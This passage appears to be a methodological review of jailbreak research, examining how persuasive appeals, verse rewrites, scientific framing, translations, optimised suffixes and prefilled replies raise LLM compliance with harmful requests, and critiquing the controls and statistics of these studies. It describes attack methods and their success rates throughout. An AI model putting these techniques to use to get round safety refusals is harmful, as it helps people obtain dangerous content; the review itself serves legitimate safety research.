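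Even the small decline under neutral text may overstate the effect of length. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped asking a question once the model had got it wrong, so accuracy could fall but never recover. If the control followed the same rule, chance errors would have accumulated over the four rounds.

Every persuasive text also named a wrong answer, while the neutral paragraphs named none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of a suggestion. For GPT-4o, the suggestion may have mattered more. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% when the text merely insisted on the wrong answer, but stayed between 79.6% and 87.4% with the three more developed appeals. QwenVL showed the opposite pattern, with 81.8% accuracy after bare insistence and 42.6% after a logical argument. A control that named the wrong answer once in an otherwise neutral paragraph would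 have shown how much of the drop in accuracy a mere mention can cause.

### Adding to an appeal or replacing it

Padding reproduced 82% of an effect in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, and neutral text reproduced 3–6% of an effect in the image study. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the padding accompanied a persuasive message, while the neutral text replaced one. Kim and colleagues' filler resembles the padding in this respect, since it accompanied an instruction full of appeals.

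All three results could be explained if extra text strengthens an appeal but does little without one. They might also differ because blank tokens and mock Latin are stranger than ordinary paragraphs, or because a model looking at an image has evidence that a model answering from memory lacks. Testing the first explanation would take four conditions (the appeal alone, the filler alone, both, and neither), and none of the three studies ran all four.

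If extra text strengthens appeals, two reasonable length controls will lead to different conclusions. Replacing a long appeal with equally long filler would remove nearly all of its effect, which suggests that the effect comes from meaning. Cutting the same appeal to one sentence might also remove much of its effect, which suggests that the effect comes from length. Both conclusions would be correct, because the effect would depend on meaning and length together.

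### From changed answers to broken refusals

Only Kim and colleagues and Shah and colleagues measured whether models stopped refusing. The other two studies measured whether a model gave up a correct answer, and their percentages don't carry over to jailbreaks. Filler may confuse a model into picking a wrong option, which is a failure in a multiple-choice test. But a confused answer to a harmful request is often useless, and a careful judge wouldn't count it as compliance. Strange or very long text may also take a request outside what safety training covered, which has no equivalent in a multiple-choice test. Length could therefore affect refusals less or more than it affects answers.

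The methods carry over better, and neutral text is a more precise control for jailbreaks than it was in the image study, where it removed both the argument and the suggested answer. In a jailbreak, the request itself specifies what the model should produce, and it stays in the prompt whatever text surrounds it. Neutral filler therefore removes only the appeal, provided the request keeps the same wording and position.

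A researcher could put a one-sentence claim of authority into a neutral paragraph and compare the result with the same paragraph containing an equally long sentence that makes no such claim. Repeating this with paragraphs of several lengths would show whether the claim raises compliance and whether it needs the surrounding text to do so.

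## How much of the effect comes from rewording the request?

A persuasive rewrite usually changes the wording of the request as well as adding an appeal. It may replace the name of a crime or weapon with a mention of a safety concern or research interest. Compliance might then rise because the request no longer sounds dangerous. There is a hint of this in the defence tests by Zeng and colleagues, whose attack almost stopped working once a trained summariser had restored the blunt wording.

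Rewording could keep the model from detecting that a request is harmful, or the model could detect the harm and still not refuse. Its answers would look the same in both cases, but measurements inside the model might distinguish them.

A neutral paraphrase of the request would most directly measure the effect of rewording alone, but persuasion studies rarely include one. The best substitutes are studies that reword requests without relying on a persuasive appeal, for example by putting them into verse, slang or another language.

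### Harmful requests in verse

Researchers have analyzed verse more thoroughly than any other kind of rewording. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) set out three hypotheses: that harmful requests would succeed more often in verse than in prose with the same meaning, that this would hold across model families, and that it would hold across kinds of harm.

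One study took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into a poem under fixed instructions, with five poems by the researchers as style examples. Each of 25 models then answered every request once in prose and once in verse. Three models voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and human labels for 600 answers agreed well with the votes. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems, so the judges were not independent of the experiment.

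The models gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of the prose requests and 43.1% of the poems, a difference of 35 percentage points. Each version got one attempt, so retries can't explain the gap. The rate rose for all nine developers and in all 12 hazard categories, with increases ranging from 24.6 points for sexual content to 44.7 for privacy. The increase varied far more between developers. The rate rose by 62 points for DeepSeek's models and by 3 for Anthropic's, and it fell from 2.3% to 0.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The second hypothesis therefore holds for the direction of the effect when each developer's models are taken together, but few individual models had an increase close to the 35-point average.

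The paper's best-known number, a 62% success rate, comes from a separate set of 20 hand-written poems. Bisconti and colleagues report no results for prose versions of those poems, so the figure measures how dangerous the poems were but can't show how much the poetic wording raised the success rate.

Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers to requests written as verse. GPT-5 answered 6.1% of the 1,200 poems unsafely, GPT-5 mini 3.7% and GPT-5 nano 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand what a metaphor refers to, or may refuse by default when a prompt is ambiguous. If the first explanation is right, a low rate of unsafe answers to elaborately reworded requests can reflect poor comprehension instead of good safety training, as it did when Wei and colleagues gave encoded requests to GPT-3.5.

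The first hypothesis was about poetic structure alone, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because turning a request into a poem also makes it longer, replaces direct terms with images and often adds a small story. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which of these weakened the refusals.

### Taking the poems apart

Several of the same researchers investigated this in a follow-up, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2026). They used the same benchmark and rewriting model but tested only one target, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose requests and 46.9% of the poems. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and no condition used prose as long as the poems, so length may account for part of the gap.

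The team then edited one poetic device at a time, removing it from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and adding it to prose requests that the model had refused. The devices included alliteration, archaic words, inverted syntax, rhyme, metre, stanza form and metaphor. Each test used 30 poem-prose pairs.

No single device decided the outcome. On average, an edit changed the verdict in about 16% of cases in either direction. Removing rhyme moved 5 of 30 poems towards refusal, and adding rhyme moved 7 of 30 prose requests towards an unsafe answer. But the researchers concluded that rhyme had not caused those seven changes, because to make the lines rhyme they had needed to replace words that typically trigger a refusal.

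Sorokoletova and colleagues then tested vocabulary directly. In one version, they moved the hazardous terms out of the prose and into the matching poem, and in another, they substituted moderately neutral terms. Only the first version changed the verdicts consistently. They conclude that verse works by combining irregular form with the loss of explicit hazardous words.

The paper supports the vocabulary half of that conclusion better than the form half, though it gives no counts for the vocabulary test. The idea that irregularities accumulate rests largely on worked examples. In one, a poem still succeeded after the team removed several devices, and failed only when almost none were left. This could happen because irregularities accumulate, but also because the last edit happened to restore a plain description of the request.

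The 16% average also lacks a baseline. Every test began with a poem that had worked or a prose request that had failed, so an edit that changed answers at random would seem to have the expected effect. A control edit that changed as many words but kept the device would show how often that happens. Without it, 5 or 7 changes out of 30 could mean that rhyme has a small effect or that answers to borderline requests are unstable.

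The follow-up prints its rewriting instructions, under which DeepSeek-R1 had to mask the original request inside the poem. A model following them will tend to remove alarming words deliberately. The 36-point gap is therefore between plain prose and verse that also conceals the request, so it probably overstates the effect verse would have if the hazardous terms stayed in.

In a smaller set of 20 hand-labelled pairs, verse made almost no difference. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and these requests covered different hazards from the main set. But a 36-point effect would usually produce a gap of about seven answers in 20 pairs, so the effect of verse seems to depend heavily on the requests or on how the poems were written.

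### What attention patterns can and can't show

Sorokoletova and colleagues also measured the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes as the model produces the next one. They recorded attention from the first 50 tokens of each answer back to the prompt and reduced it to 72 numbers per prompt, one for each combination of three stages of the answer (early, middle and late), four groups of layers and six kinds of prompt text, such as figurative language, technical terms and punctuation.

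A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from such measurements. One probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Two others distinguished safe from unsafe answers within a single format, with accuracies of 67.3% for prose and 65.8% for verse, compared with about 50% for guessing. More flexible classifiers were no better at predicting safety.

The researchers infer that the model recognises verse but fails to connect that recognition with refusal. Recognising verse is not very impressive, though, because punctuation and function words did the most to distinguish the formats, and the punctuation category included line breaks. A program that only counted line breaks could probably tell most poems from prose.

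The weak result for safety is harder to interpret. By the fiftieth token, an answer has usually either begun to help or declined, so a good internal measurement should distinguish the two fairly easily. These 72 numbers did so only a little better than chance, which may mean that attention is the wrong place to look or that averaging destroyed the useful detail. Sorokoletova and colleagues suspect that the computation behind refusal happens largely in other parts of the network. The probes therefore don't show whether the poems kept the model from detecting the harm.

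### Scientific language, one feature at a time

Verse removes alarming words, but Ge, Kirtane and colleagues left them in place in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (2025). They had GPT-4o summarise published papers in a way that presented stereotypes as beneficial, then put the summary at the start of a prompt that openly asked for a harmful, stereotyped reply to an ordinary conversation. A GPT-4 judge scored the replies from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme bias).

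GPT-4o averaged 1.71 with the summary and 0 in a zero-shot baseline without it. The smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 2.59. The instruction was explicit that the reply should be harmful, so these scores can't be the result of the request sounding innocent.

The researchers tested which features of the summary mattered by removing the authors' names, removing the journal and conference names, or rewriting the text for school pupils. On GPT-4o, removing either kind of name lowered the scores, with more replies scoring 0, while simplifying the style raised them slightly. None of the changes made much difference on GPT-4o mini.

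For GPT-4o, this is reasonable evidence that credentials contribute to the effect, because removing a name changes very little else in a long summary. Plainer language also worked slightly better, which is evidence against the idea in the paper's title that scientific *language* causes the effect. Ge and colleagues suggest that academic prose is harder to follow.

None of the three variants removed the argument that stereotypes are useful, or the sentence telling the model that the research had convinced it. Either could account for most of the effect. A summary of unrelated research with equally famous names would have isolated the effect of the credentials. The outcome is also a bias score, not a refusal rate, so a drop from 3 to 2 would count as a weaker effect even though the model complied both times.

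One of the study's defence tests, which rephrased the whole prompt while keeping its meaning, bears more directly on wording. After rephrasing, GPT-4o's average fell from 1.71 to 1.01, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 2.59 to 2.74 and the largest Llama 3.1 model's rose from 2.30 to 2.63. If the effect came purely from meaning, it should have survived rephrasing on all three models, but it survived on two.

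### Persuasion beside slang, misspelling and translation

The most useful comparison comes from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which applied persuasion and other rewordings to the same requests. It has 440 requests covering 44 kinds of risk, each reworded in 20 ways: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques of the kind Zeng and colleagues had studied, four encodings and five translations. Models answered each prompt once, so the compliance rates are based on equal numbers of attempts.

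The table shows the change in percentage points from the bare request for some of the rewordings. The last two columns are persuasion techniques.

| Model | Bare request | Slang | Misspellings | Technical terms | Malayalam | Evidence-based persuasion | Logical appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +5 | +19 | −4 | +52 | +60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | +3 | 0 | +15 | +21 | +37 | +52 |
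| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +8 | +10 | +38 | +23 | +38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +9 | +1 | +10 | +26 | +27 | +43 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | +12 | +17 | +55 | +49 | +67 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −4 | −2 | +13 | −27 | +22 | +38 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −11 | +2 | +16 | −58 | +5 | +13 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +1 | +8 | −53 | 0 | +11 |

Slang and misspellings had little effect on most models. With 440 answers per condition, differences of up to about 6 points could be due to chance. Turning the command into a question, perhaps the mildest way to soften it, changed compliance by between −13 and +2 points. An arbitrary rewording is therefore not enough to produce the results of a persuasive rewrite.

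Rewriting requests in technical terms raised compliance on all eight models, by 13.5 points on average. This style is the most likely to replace a blunt word with a neutral one, so the result fits the vocabulary explanation for verse. Compared with the technical version instead of the bare request, a logical appeal still raised compliance by 25 to 50 points on the six models that complied with 35% of bare requests or fewer. On Mistral and OpenChat, which complied with two thirds of bare requests, the logical appeal lowered compliance by 3 points and raised it by 3 points, respectively. Role play raised compliance on those two models by 30 and 28 points, more than any of the five persuasion techniques did.

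Translating a request into Malayalam adds no persuasive appeal, but it raised Llama 3 8B's compliance by 38 points, as much as a logical appeal did. On Gemma, translations into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi added 55 to 60 points, within the range of the persuasion techniques. These models could understand the languages but had probably been trained on few refusals in them. The three older or weaker models at the bottom of the table often failed to understand Malayalam, and their compliance fell.

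On some models, a large distribution shift can produce as much compliance as persuasion does. GPT-4o is the most informative exception. Its compliance changed by no more than 4 points in any of the five languages and rose by 19 points with the strongest writing style, but it rose by 52 to 65 points with the persuasion techniques. Either the appeals themselves contributed to the increase on that model, or the persuasive rewrites softened the requests much more than technical terms did.

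SORRY-Bench can't be used to separate these two explanations, because slang and misspelling leave most of a request intact, while a persuasive rewrite may replace nearly all of it. Separating them would require a neutral paraphrase as mild as the persuasive version. Xie and colleagues also warn that answers to persuasive prompts sometimes contain a list that looks like compliance but doesn't meet the request. They included such cases in the human labels used to train their judge, which should make it less likely to count these answers as compliance but won't eliminate the error.

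Newer models remain sensitive to rewording. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 20 rewordings on 17 model configurations. The small model Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 13.1% of requests in their original form and 91.5% under the most effective rewording. For Qwen3 models of several sizes, the highest compliance rates were 93–95% with reasoning switched off and 98–99% with it on.

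Each of these figures is the highest of 20 results, so it shows that some rewording defeats the model, but not that persuasion does. Taking the highest result also tends to inflate the figure through luck, although with 440 requests luck could add only a few points.

### Does the model still register the harm?

If rewording a request hides its danger from the model, some internal signal of harmfulness should weaken when the wording changes. Researchers look for such signals by averaging the model's internal activity over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then taking the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction, and the strength of a new prompt's activity along it serves as the signal.

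Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a signal inside chat models that controls refusal. When they removed it, the models answered most harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

One study tested gibberish suffixes, like the ones GCG produces, on the small model Qwen 1.8B. It compared 128 harmful requests in three forms: alone, with a suffix optimised to defeat refusals, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. The model's refusal signal was strong for the requests alone and with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, the signal dropped to about the level of harmless requests, and parts of the model that normally attended to the request attended to the suffix instead.

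The random suffixes properly control for length and strangeness, which few studies of this kind do. The result agrees with Vega and colleagues' finding that adding a random string is less effective than simply retrying the prompt. It also shows that a refusal signal can drop sharply even when every alarming word remains in the prompt. However, Arditi and colleagues examined only one model and one optimised suffix, and no persuasive text.

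A model's refusal signal can be weak whether or not the model has recognized the harm in a request. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by reading the model's activity at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting marks that chat software adds. They chose these points because they had noticed that models may stop refusing when the marks are missing. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests at the first point, but at the second they resembled harmless requests that the model had accepted.

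Zhao and colleagues tested whether the first signal concerned harm by describing a harmless request to the model and asking whether it could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at no. A reader commenting on their summary objected that answering "no" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that they named the signal for what it does, which is produce words of refusal, and that it may not represent a decision to decline. The objection doesn't apply to the harm signal, which is the one that matters for rewording.

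The guard that reads the harm signal caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen2. If those prompts had worked mainly by hiding the harm, the guard should have missed most of them. So in the cases it caught, Qwen2 detected harm in the reworded request but complied anyway. The new wording may have hidden the harm in the remaining quarter.

Results for PAIR, an automated rewriting attack, point the other way. Chua and colleagues found that it suppresses the harm signal until the model begins to reply. However, its successful prompts left the refusal signal active. Oddly, the model complied anyway, which suggests that neither signal determines the outcome alone.

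PAIR may disguise requests more thoroughly than a single persuasive rewrite because it keeps revising until something works. Its revisions may also turn the request into a different, milder one. The harm signal may also depend partly on style. Chua and colleagues built theirs from 300 blunt commands in AdvBench and 300 ordinary chat messages, which differ in tone as well as harmfulness. A courteous rewrite would then score lower even if the model had interpreted the request correctly. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal varies more between kinds of risk than the refusal signal does, so a signal built from one set of requests may be less reliable on another.

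Experiments that alter these signals need their own controls. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Restoring the harm signal brought back refusals more often than a random signal of equal strength did, by 34 points in one test and 17 in another, but the random signal still reproduced between a third and a half of the effect. Restoring the model's complete internal state at that point brought refusals back every time. Inserting the state from a harmless request did too, so the perfect score came from disruption rather than anything about harm.

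Studies of persuasion have not yet combined these measurements with a control for wording. A researcher could record both signals for each persuasive prompt and for a neutral paraphrase of the same request. If the harm signal fell equally in both, the new wording would explain the drop. If the harm signal was the same in both but only the persuasive prompt weakened refusal, the persuasive appeal would be the more likely cause of the weaker refusal.

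## What do matched pairs of persuasive and neutral prompts show?

In two studies at the Wharton School, Meincke and colleagues avoided the problem of rewording by keeping the request the same within each pair of prompts and, in most pairs, replacing the appeal with neutral text. Models complied more often with the persuasive prompts in nearly every comparison, which is some of the best evidence that they can respond to the content of an appeal. But both studies repeated a small number of prompts many times, so the average effect of persuasion is much less certain than the number of conversations suggests.

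### The preliminary study

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Their persuasive prompts used seven principles from Cialdini, one of the researchers: authority, commitment (getting a small yes first), liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (what others do) and unity (a shared identity). For each request, they used a persuasive prompt and a control prompt per principle, and they sent each of the 28 prompts to the model 1,000 times.

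The model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. Persuasion raised compliance by an average of 39 percentage points for the insult request and 38 for the drug request, but the effect varied widely between principles. For the drug request, it ranged from −0.3 points for liking to 99.3 for commitment.

The effect was smaller with other requests. Meincke and colleagues tested three more insults and two more drugs in a further 70,000 conversations and found that persuasive prompts raised compliance by 28 percentage points. They also ran a pilot on the larger GPT-4o with 49 combinations of request and principle. The control prompt already got 100% compliance in 12 of these, and neither prompt got any compliance in 10. In the remaining 27, average compliance rose from 23% to 33%. Across all 49, the increase was at most about 6 points, because the appeal could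 not or did not raise compliance in 22 of them.

### One request with seven control texts

The drug request was worded identically in all seven controls of the preliminary study, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. The commitment control contained only the request, so the table also shows how much each persuasive prompt raised compliance above the level for the request alone.

| Principle | Text added in the control | Control | Appeal | Lift over control | Lift over bare request |
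|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Assurance from someone who knows nothing about AI | 4.7% | 95.2% | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Commitment | None | 0.7% | 100.0% | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Liking | Praise for human beings | 99.9% | 99.6% | −0.3 | 98.9 |
| Reciprocity | A favour that took little time | 85.4% | 92.3% | 6.9 | 91.6 |
| Scarcity | Unlimited time to help | 47.9% | 77.0% | 29.1 | 76.3 |
| Social proof | A claim that 8% of models complied | 1.0% | 17.5% | 16.5 | 16.8 |
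| Unity | A remark about feeling misunderstood | 29.6% | 54.2% | 24.6 | 53.5 |

The liking control praised humanity rather than the model, asked for a favour and mentioned chemistry. It raised compliance by 99 points over the bare request, about as much as the strongest appeal did. It is hard to say which part was responsible, because the unity control also asked for a favour and had only 29.6% compliance, while the authority control mentioned chemistry and had 4.7%.

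The matched controls make a large difference to the result. On average, the appeals raised compliance with this request by 76 points over the bare request but by only 38 over their own controls. A study without matched controls would have credited persuasion with twice as much. It would also have concluded that flattery works extremely well, when praising people instead of the model did just as well. (The pair can't show that flattery has no effect, because its control left almost no room for improvement.)

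Some of the controls changed compliance themselves, which distorts the lift. The bare insult request got 18.8% compliance, while the unity control got only 2.1%. In the published example, the model responds with sympathy to the user's remark about feeling misunderstood. The unity appeal got 46.5%, a lift of 44 points over its control but only 28 over the bare request.

The scarcity pair has a different weakness. Both versions begin by asking for help with an unnamed task, and both include the same reply from the model, agreeing to help. That reply is a small commitment, which may explain why the scarcity control did so much better than the bare drug request. The pair still isolates the effect of the deadline, but only on a model that has already agreed to help.

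The authority pair gives the most convincing result in the table. Its two prompts differ only in whether the person vouching for the user is a famous AI developer or an unknown man with no knowledge of AI. Compliance was 4.7% with the unknown man and 95.2% with the developer. The control got slightly more compliance than the bare request, so it didn't create this gap by lowering compliance. The pair can't separate the effects of expertise, fame and the particular name.

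### The 2026 study

The main study, by Meincke and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2026. It tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. Every request asked how to make a regulated substance. To avoid hand-picking the substances, the researchers took them from official US lists, grouped them by pharmacological category, and ran a pilot on each one. They then drew one substance from each of six categories, using only those for which models sometimes complied and sometimes refused.

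The study tested three models with six substances, seven persuasion principles and two kinds of prompt, control and persuasive. It ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations, or 126,000 in total, and a judge model scored the answers on a three-level scale. Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. Persuasive prompts increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was significant in 19.

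The published examples show how the pairs differ. They all come from tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, but the rates are averages over all three models and six substances.

| Principle | What the appeal changes in the example | Control | Appeal | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Unity | A sister asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |
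| Reciprocity | The user copied out notes by hand instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Liking | Praise for the model's explanations replaces a remark that it has discussed the subject before | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Scarcity | An extra detail implies that the system will soon shut down | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | An extra clause describes what other students do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Commitment | An earlier exchange shows the model answering an easier request | 47% | 83% | 36 |

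The authority pair is the most closely matched. Both versions include the scientist and the stranger, and they differ only in which of them asks the question. The mention of a famous name, length, and the wording of the request therefore can't explain the 10-point difference.

The unity pair is nearly as closely matched, and in one case its effect was much larger. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that replacing the stranger with a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about a steroid from 6% to 66%. But the listener also knows a sister, so the pair differs in familiarity as well as shared identity. Testing a request from a neighbour or colleague would show how much of the effect comes from familiarity alone.

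In two other pairs, the control contains a weaker form of the appeal. The reciprocity control also does the model a favour, so the 7 points measure the effect of the extra effort of copying by hand, not of the favour itself. The social proof control already mentions that university courses commonly discuss the subject, which makes the request sound normal even without the extra clause. Both lifts probably understate what each principle would add to a prompt that lacked it.

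### The commitment pair

The commitment prompts are much less closely matched than the other pairs. The persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the user asks about an easier substance and the model explains how to make it. The control has no earlier exchange. The two versions therefore differ in length, in the number of turns, and in whether the model has its own earlier answer as an example to follow. Commitment also has the largest lift, at 36 points, compared with an average of about 12 for the other six principles.

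A stricter control would include an earlier exchange that doesn't commit the model to anything relevant, such as Jordan's harmless question. Jordan tested all three models from the Wharton study, and asking that question first lowered compliance with the final request from 29.8% to 0.3% on Haiku 4.5, from 46.0% to 11.5% on GPT-5 mini, and from 14.2% to 3.7% on Gemini 3 Flash. If the same holds for drug requests, an earlier exchange alone can't explain the commitment effect, and the lift over a stricter control might be larger than 36 points. But Jordan's requests were for opinions, so the comparison is uncertain.

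The Wharton experiment also leaves open why the earlier answer affects the model's response. The model may be staying consistent with that answer, as people may do when they agree to a larger request after a small one. Or it may be continuing a pattern of answered questions, as in the usual explanation of many-shot jailbreaks. Both accounts predict the same result in this experiment. Researchers could separate them by presenting the same earlier exchange as a conversation between two other people, so that the model would still have an example to imitate but would have made no commitment.

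A similar dispute arose when Lehr and colleagues reported that GPT-4o shows something like human cognitive dissonance, the tendency to adjust one's beliefs to fit one's past behaviour. Cummins and colleagues objected, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme and unintuitive effects on a model's answers. They called the results "context window effects", meaning effects of whatever text the conversation already contains. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) replied, in *Reply to Cummins et al*, that they had claimed only that the model mimics the human pattern, and offered new data against the objection. The same objection could be raised against the commitment pair in the Wharton studies and the liking control that got 99.9% in the preliminary study, though it wasn't aimed at those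 studies.

### The appeals against the bare request

In both studies, most control prompts added other text to the request, so the 35.3% control rate does not measure how often models answer a plain request. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) nevertheless describes the preliminary controls as simply asking for the prohibited action.

In the 2026 example, only the commitment control is a bare request. If the same is true across all models and substances, bare requests got 47% compliance, more than the persuasive prompts got for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. For the other six principles, compliance averaged 34% with the control text and 46% with the appeal, so the neutral text lowered compliance by about 13 points and the appeals roughly restored it.

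Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user can raise compliance with well-known persuasion tactics and no technical skill. For four of the seven principles, however, that user might have done at least as well by asking plainly. This weakens the practical warning but doesn't undermine the matched comparison.

It is unclear why the neutral text lowered compliance. Several prompts cast the model as a chemistry student being asked a question, and newer models may have learned to refuse more often when a prompt sets up an invented scene. But the social proof control also casts the model as a student, and its compliance rate was 57%.

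### Why repeated conversations are not independent tests

Suppose a researcher tests whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, using 20 of each and a thousand volunteers. If the chosen nouns happen to be short and familiar, the result will be highly statistically significant but weak evidence about nouns in general. Another researcher using different words could get an equally significant result in the opposite direction. Adding volunteers won't help, because they all see the same words.

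The psychologist Herbert Clark described this error, now known as the fixed-effect fallacy, in 1973. Judd, Westfall and Kenny made the same point about social psychology in 2012. A factor is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the items tested, and random if those items stand for a larger population. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Clark's argument to language models and warns that intuition is a poor guide to which details matter, since a change that makes no difference to people may greatly affect a model.

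In the Wharton studies, the prompts correspond to the nouns and verbs. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that a model's repeated answers to one prompt, in fresh conversations with the same settings, may be independent draws from its output distribution. These answers are good evidence of how often the model complies with that prompt, but they provide no information about how it would respond to the same principle worded differently.

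*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines the reverse mistake of testing many prompts with one answer each and treating random variation between answers as an effect of the prompts. The Wharton studies avoid this by collecting hundreds of answers per combination. Their weakness is the small number of wordings. The 2026 Wharton study's published description mentions one pair of prompts for each principle, and the preliminary study shows one pair for each combination of principle and request.

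### How wide the margin of error becomes

Treating every conversation as independent gives a very precise estimate. The 2026 study had 63,000 conversations with each kind of prompt, so the standard error of the lift is

√[(0.353 × 0.647 + 0.513 × 0.487) / 63,000] ≈ 0.0028

or 0.28 percentage points. The 95% margin is then about ±0.5 points around a lift of 16.

Estimating how well persuasion works in general requires a different calculation, which treats the seven principles as a sample of ways to persuade. The seven observations are then 10, 36, 7, 7, 9, 19 and 22 points. Their mean is 15.7 and their standard deviation is 10.7, so the standard error is 10.7 / √7, or about 4.1 points. For seven observations, the 95% margin is 2.45 standard errors, so the interval runs from roughly 6 to 26 points. It is about 18 times as wide as the first interval.

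Collecting more conversations would barely narrow it. With W pairs of prompts and n conversations for each prompt, the variance of the average lift is

τ²/W + v/(W × n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true lift between pairs, and v is the variance due to randomness in single answers. Increasing n shrinks only the second term. In the 2026 study, n is 9,000 when the results for all models and substances are combined, and the second term is already negligible. With a tenth as many conversations, the margin would have grown only from ±9.9 to about ±10.1 points. Writing four pairs for each principle would have narrowed it far more.

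In the preliminary study, the same calculation gives an interval of about 9 to 68 points around the lift of 38.7, instead of ±1 point. The study's main regression treated the 28,000 conversations as independent. Its standard errors allowed for some groups of answers varying more than others, but not for a thousand answers sharing one prompt.

The wide intervals are rough because they rest on only seven observations, and one of these, commitment, is an outlier. Without it, the 2026 interval runs from about 6 to 19 points. Cialdini's principles are also not a random sample. The lift varies between them partly because the principles really differ and partly because of accidents of wording, and with only one pair for each principle, we can't separate the two. For authority alone, we can't calculate a margin that covers other wordings, because a single pair doesn't show how much the lift varies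 with wording.

The ±0.5-point margin is valid only for these exact prompts, models and substances, and few people would be interested in a claim that narrow.

### What the significant results establish

Each of the 21 combinations of model and principle had 3,000 conversations with each kind of prompt, enough for an increase of about 2.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. The 19 significant results therefore show that the models responded differently to the two prompts, but so would many pairs of prompts that have nothing to do with persuasion. For example, results for the preliminary control prompts differed by up to 99 points, though none of those prompts contained a persuasive appeal.

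The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence. If they were accidents of wording, each principle would be about as likely to favour the control as the appeal, and the chance of all seven favouring the appeal would be about 1 in 128. The 21 combinations of principle and model aren't 21 independent tests, because they share the same seven principles and a lucky wording could work on all three models.

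However, this argument assumes that the researchers did not choose the wordings for their effectiveness. According to a note in the preliminary study, Meincke and colleagues calibrated the prompts separately for each principle to avoid compliance rates near 0% or 100%. Two of the researchers, Meincke and Shapiro, told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a tactic and resist it. For these models they used subtler prompts, such as one that placed a deadline among routine technical details.

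So some wordings of the same principles apparently lower compliance, and the main study used wordings designed to avoid that. Jordan describes the study as preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan in advance. This guards against changing the analysis to suit the results, but it doesn't make the chosen prompts typical of how people use authority or urgency. The results support the claim that some persuasive wordings work on these models, and the preliminary paper calls its own findings an "existence proof". The average result is weaker evidence of what a wording picked at random would do.

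Statistical methods for this problem already exist. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a model with separate random effects for the session and for the prompt or scenario. Its example lets the baseline vary between prompts, and the notes suggest also letting the effect of the condition vary where the design allows it. Persuasion studies need to model variation in the effect because an appeal may work in one wording and fail in another. Estimating that variation requires several wordings of each principle.

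Jordan used a simpler version of this approach, treating the 60 requests as the unit of analysis instead of the 600 conversations in each condition. For Opus 5, the lift was 36.5 points, with an interval from 28 to 45. Treating the conversations as independent would have given a margin of about ±5 points. Jordan says, though, that these requests don't support any claim about persuasion in general.

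### The "parahuman" reading

Meincke and colleagues interpret their results as "parahuman" behaviour, meaning that models respond to social cues much as people do. They consider the most plausible explanation to be that models learn which responses usually follow such cues, because training text contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours or helping relatives. In their account, human raters then reinforce the pattern by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. They acknowledge that they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

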